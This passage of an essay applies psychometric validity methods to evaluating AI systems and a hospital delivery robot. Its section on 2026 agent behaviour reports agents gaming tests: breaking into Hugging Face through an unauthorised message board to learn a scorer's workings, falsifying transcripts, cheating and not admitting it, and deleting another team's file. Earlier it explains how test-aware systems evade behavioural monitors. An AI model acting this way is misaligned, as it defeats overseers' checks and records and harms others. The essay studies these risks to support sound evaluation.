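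These scales work reasonably well. In *Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders* (2003), Richard Rogers and colleagues combined dozens of studies and found that people faking illness scored about two standard deviations above genuine patients on one of the best scales. Hiding problems is harder to detect. In *Underreporting of Psychopathology on the MMPI-2* (2002), Ruth Baer and Joshua Miller found that people hiding problems differed from honest respondents by about 1.25 standard deviations on average. If each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.92 and 0.81.

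When an AI system makes dangerous conduct look safe, that is closer to hiding problems, so the lower figure is more relevant. Most of these studies told some participants to fake, and people who fake without being told to may behave differently. People coached on how the scales work also tend to be harder to catch.

An honest person can also score high on a social desirability scale. *Role of Social Desirability in Personality Testing for Personnel Selection* (1996), a review by Deniz Ones and colleagues, found that the scores partly reflected real emotional stability and conscientiousness, and that adjusting personality scores for them didn't improve predictions of job performance. AI monitors have a similar problem, because a plan that looks strange may be a new and better way of doing the job. So a company should treat a high suspicion score as a reason to get evidence from another source,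 rather than subtract it from a safety score and trust the result.

The closest equivalent of a validity scale for AI agents is a planted opportunity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds such opportunities to computer tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent takes one, without relying on a human or AI judge's opinion of a long log. Like the Lie scale, this method measures only whether the agent takes the planted opportunity. An agent might recognise it and avoid it, but still cheat in another way.

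### When the subject understands the test

A validity scale depends on designers knowing something about the test that the people taking it don't. This is usually a safe assumption with job applicants, but it may not be with an AI system that has read the research on its own evaluation, can examine the test software and gets thousands of attempts. Training can also unintentionally coach the system, because it rewards whatever behaviour gets past the checks.

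The limits of testing such a system by its behaviour are partly mathematical. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) compares a clean system with one that somebody has tampered with. Let ε be how much their behaviour differs on the test inputs, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. With N test results, the chance of correctly calling the tampered system "tampered" can exceed the chance of wrongly calling the clean one "tampered" by at most

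Nε

If ε is 1 in 100,000, 1,000 tests give an advantage of no more than one percentage point. If the systems behave identically on the test inputs, no number of tests can distinguish them, however good the judge. Testing therefore could not identify a system that recognises tests and misbehaves only elsewhere.

The theorem takes the test inputs as fixed, so it doesn't apply if testers can choose inputs on which the two systems differ, or can examine something other than behaviour. Inspectors who need to trust a physical sensor can test it with unpredictable inputs. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) compares two series of radiation measurements taken with the same random sequence of settings. Radioactive decay is random, so two genuine counts of about 1,000 should typically differ by about 45 (√2,000). Much larger differences suggest that something has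 changed. Differences that are far too small are also suspicious because they might mean the device is replaying old data.

This works because the inspectors control the settings and understand the physics of the source. It checks whether the sensor responds properly, but not whether someone has replaced the object in front of it.

The ability to change the test matters even more than the ability to understand it. A job applicant can lie on every question but can't normally rewrite the questions, the scoring key or the psychologist's notes, whereas an agent with enough access to a computer might change all three. Adding more trick questions wouldn't help, because the agent could change those answers too. Psychometrics has little to offer here. The remedy is ordinary security, which means keeping the scoring software and records where the agent can't reach them, along with an independent record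 of what happened.

### How agents behaved in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They appeared to do so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

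The designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents understood this better than the designers did. These agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. The agents also expected the scorer to check the records of their work and reject any success achieved by a method that wasn't allowed, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out more about the scorer for the others.

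The agents also tried to falsify their records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated were false in places. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the falsifications they saw were small, easily noticed tests, and that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators found no case in which an agent had altered the original source of the transcripts after the fact. This supports keeping records out of an agent's reach, but the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable, and their data was missing some activity.

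Asking agents whether they cheated is not a reliable substitute for good records. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

More recent models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

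These rates measure cheating, which is a much broader category than measurement tampering. Gray Swan's test counts tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and the storage reading afterward was accurate. A low cheating rate is good news, but it doesn't establish how often a model would falsify a reading if that were the easiest way to succeed.

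What counts as cheating can also depend on the instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's Astra model to play chess in a test of its "ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games. When the instructions also defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own reasoning, Astra didn't use the program in any of five games. Five games are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 45 per cent, but even that would be a large drop. Some of what looks like dishonesty may come from unclear requirements.

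Cheating rates for agents working alone may also be a poor guide to cheating rates in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent did. When the cheat they saw had been rejected by an AI reviewer, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44 per cent among those with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. A company that tests one agent at a time could therefore badly underestimate the risk from agents that share their work. If a monitor catches a cheat, the company should remove it from the shared record before other agents see it.

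## Combining the evidence into an argument for a particular use

A company may have calibrated its sensors, compared its proxy with injury records and kept its logs where the AI system can't change them. It still has to decide whether this evidence justifies letting the system operate in a particular place. Good evidence on one point can't make up for a gap elsewhere. A perfectly calibrated force gauge, for instance, is little help if people get hurt without being touched. Kane's method of validation helps find such gaps because it requires people to write down every step between the sensor reading and the decision.

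### Stating each inference

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, warned that test developers without guidance on which evidence to collect may pick whatever is easiest to get. In his method, the developer first writes an *interpretive argument*, which sets out the inferences and assumptions that lead from a score to a decision. These are then evaluated in a *validity argument*, with most attention given to the most doubtful.

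In Kane's example, a college uses an algebra test to decide which students can start calculus and which need a remedial course first. The obvious assumptions are that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, and that the pass mark is in the right place. Two other assumptions are easier to miss, namely that the remedial course works and that students who pass the test would gain little from the course. If either of these is false, a perfectly accurate test could still lead to bad placements.

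The college needn't study every assumption equally. Hardly anyone doubts that calculus requires algebra, but the pass mark deserves a proper study. The college also can't check everything, because each check introduces assumptions of its own. Psychologists who measure reaction times, for example, trust their electronic timers unless they have a specific reason to doubt them.

The weakest step in an argument matters most, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an argument has five independent steps, four of them 99 per cent likely to hold and one 70 per cent likely. The chance that all five hold is 67 per cent. Making one of the strong steps certain raises this only to 68 per cent, while improving the weak step to 90 per cent raises it to 86 per cent.

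*The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024) lays out each inference using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model. In Toulmin's example, the *datum* is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the *claim* is that he is a British subject. The *warrant* is the general rule connecting them, that people born in Bermuda are usually British subjects, and nationality law is its *backing*. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the claim fails, such as Harry having become an American. The paper links inferences into a chain by using the claim from one as the datum for the next.

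When a check fails, the developer can abandon the test, redesign it or claim less. How much of the argument the developer must give up depends on which part failed. If the calculus teacher covers the necessary algebra in class, the test no longer identifies who is ready for calculus, but it may still measure algebra. If students fail because they can't understand the wording of the questions, both claims are doubtful.

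### Safety cases

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power, railways and defence write a similar document called a *safety case*. It is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The engineers usually start with the overall claim and divide it into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Toulmin's model also influenced the diagrams they use.

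Although Kane works from the score to the decision and safety engineers work back from the decision to the evidence, their finished arguments can look very similar. A safety case is broader because it can include evidence that doesn't depend on the system's readings, such as a calculation that a motor is too weak to break a bone. A company could therefore use a validity argument as the part of its safety case that covers a sensor-based monitor.

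People can follow either method as a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the document was full of errors and that many people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. Concentrating on the most doubtful assumptions offers some protection against this, provided the people who choose them don't need a particular answer.

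A validity argument can also look complete before anyone has assessed the quality of its evidence. In *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes*, Hawkins, Elsworth and colleagues (2021) matched 57 pieces of published evidence to the inferences behind a health questionnaire, but deliberately left assessing the quality of that evidence for later work. A company that stopped there would have evidence for every inference but wouldn't know whether any of it was good.

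### A hospital delivery robot

In this invented example, a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry medicines and linen through its corridors without an escort, provided it doesn't harm people. The robot's front bumper measures force, and a laser scanner measures distances at ankle height. A trip counts as *clear* if the bumper registers no more than 50 newtons and the scanner detects nobody within 30 centimetres while the robot is moving. The robot has made 20,000 trips at another hospital, and all but 12 were clear.

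| Inference | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading to physical state:** on a clear trip, the robot hit nobody hard | Pushes of known force on every side; staged collisions with standing, seated and lying dummies | The robot hits a seated dummy's raised leg and records a clear trip | Restore the escort, add a sensor at that height and repeat the tests |
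| **Physical state to injury:** if the robot hit nobody hard, it injured nobody | Contact tests, medical advice about frail patients, injury reports collected independently of the robot | A patient falls while stepping out of the robot's way | Slow the robot down, keep it off that ward and add close passes to the proxy |
| **Tested site to new site:** clear trips mean the same here | A survey of how the buildings and patients differ; staged tests repeated here | The robot stops too late on a ramp | Bar it from ramps or limit its speed there |
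| **Present to future:** this will still be true in six months | Weekly checks with known weights; staged tests after every update; logs the robot's software can't alter | After an update, clear trips increase but the robot detects fewer dummies | Restore the old software and recheck the earlier inferences |
| **All of these to permission:** the robot should run without an escort | A comparison with human porters that covers injuries, delays and staff workload | The robot repeatedly blocks emergency trolleys | Restrict its hours and routes, or withdraw permission |

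The warrant for the first inference is that any hard contact is made with the bumper or happens within the scanner's view. A leg in plaster, sticking out from a wheelchair, may be too high for either sensor to detect. If a staged test showed this, the 20,000 trips would be much weaker evidence, because nobody would know how many had included an unrecorded collision.

The inference from physical state to injury is probably the weakest. The contact limits for robots come from tests on healthy adults, not patients. A bump that a porter would hardly notice might tear an elderly patient's skin or knock over someone who is unsteady. The hospital can't ethically test this on patients, so it should depend less on this inference. For example, it could require the robot to stop before touching anyone and keep it away from wards with many frail patients.

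The ramp shows how a small difference between sites can matter. A robot moving at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 1 metre per second, a robot that brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared on a level floor stops in 0.33 metres. On the way down a ramp that drops 1 metre in every 12, gravity cancels about 0.8 metres per second squared of that deceleration, so the robot needs about 0.73 metres. A scanner that detects people in time on a level floor may therefore detect them too late on the ramp. The evidence from the old hospital would still hold there, but it would not support the same conclusion about the new one.

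Evidence can also come from testing a less dangerous system in place of a critical one, such as a robot vacuum cleaner in place of an automated car, as Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues (2024) propose in *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems*. They match systems on features such as environment, purpose, algorithm and programming language, then test the similarity. In their example, the vacuum cleaner and a weed-killing robot get identical entries, including the highest rating for risk to people. Their template has no entry for weight or stopping distance, which a hospital would need to know before relying on tests of a lighter robot.

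Both the robot and the people around it may change over time. Visitors who have learned that it always stops may start walking in front of it. If its developers also use clear trips to train its route planner, the planner may start choosing routes where the sensors miss more. The hospital should therefore make permission expire after a fixed time or a software update, whichever comes first.

The final inference depends on what would happen without the robot, just as the college's placement system depends on whether the remedial course works. Porters also bump into people, and without the robot a nurse might have to leave a patient to collect medicines. Raymond and colleagues point out that the effects of using a test can be established only once it is in use. This also applies to the robot, so the first permission has to be provisional. It might let the robot travel alone in level corridors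 at night for three months, with an escort everywhere else.

It can be reasonable to approve a measure for only some uses. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* describes a checklist for assessing how well people set up a surgical robot. The evidence supports using the checklist to give trainees feedback, but not yet to accredit them.

### Three ways to organise the work

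In 2020, Jennifer Goldsack and colleagues set out V3, a scheme for evaluating wearable and other digital sensors used in medicine. For a device that estimates walking speed, *verification* checks the sensor itself, for instance by moving it in a known way on a bench. *Analytical validation* checks whether the algorithm converts the sensor's data into the right walking speed, by comparing its output with a trusted measurement of the same people. *Clinical validation* checks whether that speed reflects something medically meaningful in the device's intended patients.

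V3 separates two faults that can each make the inference from a sensor reading to a physical state wrong. The robot's scanner may measure distances incorrectly, or it may measure them correctly while the software mistakes a patient for a drip stand. Different people would have to fix these faults, so the hospital should test for them separately. However, V3 wasn't designed for devices that choose their own actions, and a measure that passes all three of its steps may still be a poor reason to let a robot run.

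A comparison between two robots needs further checks. Suppose one supplier reports 3 collisions in 2,000 trips and another reports 9 in 12,000. The rates are 1.5 and 0.75 per 1,000 trips, so the second robot looks twice as safe. But perhaps it ran mostly at night, or its supplier ignored light touches. Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract* for such comparisons, in which evaluators state five things before interpreting the data:

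- what capability they are evaluating, and why the recorded outcome represents it;
- how many opportunities each system had to fail;
- which places and conditions the conclusion covers;
- how events get recorded and classified;
- who controls the data, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluators are.

Safety cases usually concern one system, so the main addition here is a set of conditions for comparing several systems. Lin and colleagues also want evaluators to plan before deployment, because a hospital that never counted trips can't reconstruct the number later. The supplier usually has the best logs but also has an interest in the result, which is a reason for outside audits. The contract is still a concept that Lin and colleagues haven't applied to a real comparison.

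Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start with the claim and ask how far it goes beyond the measurement. High accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions is fairly direct evidence that an AI model can answer similar questions. It takes much more evidence to conclude that the model can reason in general.

The hospital can directly measure whether the robot stops for dummies in this corridor. The main questions about that claim are whether the tests cover enough situations and whether the results carry over to other conditions. If the claim is that the robot will cause few reported injuries, the hospital needs evidence that the tests predict this different measurable outcome. If the claim is that the robot is safe, the hospital would have to define safety, which is a construct, and show how its measures relate to that definition and to each other.

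This approach lets people keep a narrow, useful claim when a broad one fails. Salaudeen and colleagues also accept that a test may be valid for predicting an outcome even if nobody can say exactly what construct it measures. Relying on such a test is reasonable for many uses, but risky when developers train a system on it.

### What a mathematical guarantee would assume

Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI want to go beyond testing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. It proposes a quantitative guarantee for AI systems with three parts: a *world model* that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines acceptable effects, and a *verifier* that proves the system meets the specification according to the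 model. In Jackson's notation, the world model supplies much of E, the environment assumptions.

To guard against Goodhart's law, Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system could, at least in theory, satisfy completely, so that optimisation pressure can end. They also suggest combining several specifications. Both precautions are sensible, but someone still has to show that satisfying the specifications keeps people unharmed. In one of their examples, a household robot has to ensure "no harm comes to humans", and its world model covers the layout of homes, the tasks and the robot's constraints. The example is only a sketch, but a proof about injuries would also need a model of people's bodies and how they move.

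The programme would use sensor hardware with a proof that it meets its specification and a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. This would greatly strengthen the inference from a sensor's reading to the physical state. But even a perfectly working sensor would not detect a patient hidden behind a linen trolley. Dalrymple and colleagues also want monitors that check the model's assumptions during operation and trigger a backup action if an assumption fails. The hospital could use such a monitor to stop the robot when it enters a corridor nobody has tested.

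A guarantee also weakens over time if the model might be wrong. If the chance of a modelling error is at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps will in fact be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 100,000 and the robot makes 10,000 decisions a day, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for a day but only 50 per cent for a week. The robot may be much safer than that, but the proof alone wouldn't establish it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good argument for writing the model down, but the hospital still needs to test it.

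### Whether engineers already do this

An engineer might object that the hospital example didn't need psychology. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Validation of safety requirements* already tells robot developers to show that their safety requirements are sufficient for safe behaviour in the intended environment. It also recommends consulting various groups, because they may disagree about what is safe enough. Metrology, the science of measurement, has well-developed methods for calibrating instruments and calculating uncertainty. It also has a term, *definitional uncertainty*, for the uncertainty that comes from describing the measured quantity in limited detail.

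The objection is stronger because researchers in the field often ignore its advice themselves, so engineers might reasonably hesitate to take it. Schimmack found that psychologists rarely estimate how valid their measures are, and Raymond and colleagues report that studies in medical education often omit the argument that Kane's method requires.

Hanna Wallach and colleagues defend the opposite view in a 2025 paper, where they call the evaluation of generative AI "a social science measurement challenge". They use a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier developed for contested ideas such as democracy. Researchers start with a *background concept*, the loose collection of meanings that people attach to a word. They turn it into a *systematised concept*, an explicit definition, and only then design an instrument to measure it. According to Salaudeen and colleagues,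 Wallach and colleagues criticise AI evaluators for not separating the definition of a concept from the design of the instrument.

In the hospital, it would be useful to separate defining harm from choosing a bumper threshold. A nurse may count a patient's fear of the robot as harm, while a manager counts only injuries. If the team goes straight to choosing a threshold, it settles that disagreement without discussing it. Calibration can't resolve the disagreement, because a gauge can be accurate to a tenth of a newton whichever of them is right. But a good safety engineer who consulted both of them would probably discover the disagreement even without this separation.

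The case for psychometrics is stronger when there is no reference instrument and the evidence consists of many test items. Stewart and colleagues compared statistical models of HarmBench responses and found that a single refusal score combined different things. Calibrating the judges wouldn't have revealed this, because the problem could exist even if the judges graded every item correctly. So the objection is mostly right about bumpers and stopping distances, where engineers can create the true state and compare it with the reading, but it is much less convincing for attributes such as a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

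### Whether consequences affect validity

Hawkins and colleagues explain that Messick counted the values behind an interpretation of a score, and the consequences of using the score, as part of its validity. Critics such as the education researcher James Popham agreed that people should study these consequences but objected to making them part of validity. A measurement can be accurate even if somebody uses it badly, and calling it invalid for that reason makes it harder to tell whether to fix the instrument or the policy.

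A blood test for prostate cancer illustrates the dispute. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, note that the test is highly reliable and strongly associated with the disease, but that doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening. The result is often high when there is no cancer, which leads to needless biopsies and anxiety. Treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. The false alarms concern what a high result means, so Popham could accept them as evidence about validity. The lack of benefit from treatment would be a reason not to screen even if the test never made a mistake. The test is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

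The American testing standards take a middle position, treating consequences as evidence about validity when they are traceable to a flaw in the measurement, such as construct underrepresentation. Suppose patients start falling as they hurry out of the robot's way, and the robot's trips still count as clear. The falls show that the proxy misses a kind of injury. Now suppose the hospital dismisses its porters, who used to notice patients in distress. That may be a serious harm, but it doesn't make the bumper readings less accurate.

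Popham's separation makes it easier to see what needs fixing, and Kane's method can accommodate it by giving the decision its own inference. But using a score can change what the score means, as Campbell's law predicts. If the hospital pays the supplier a bonus for clear trips, the supplier may raise the bumper's threshold or send the robot only along empty corridors, so the hospital would have to recheck the inference from clear trips to injuries.
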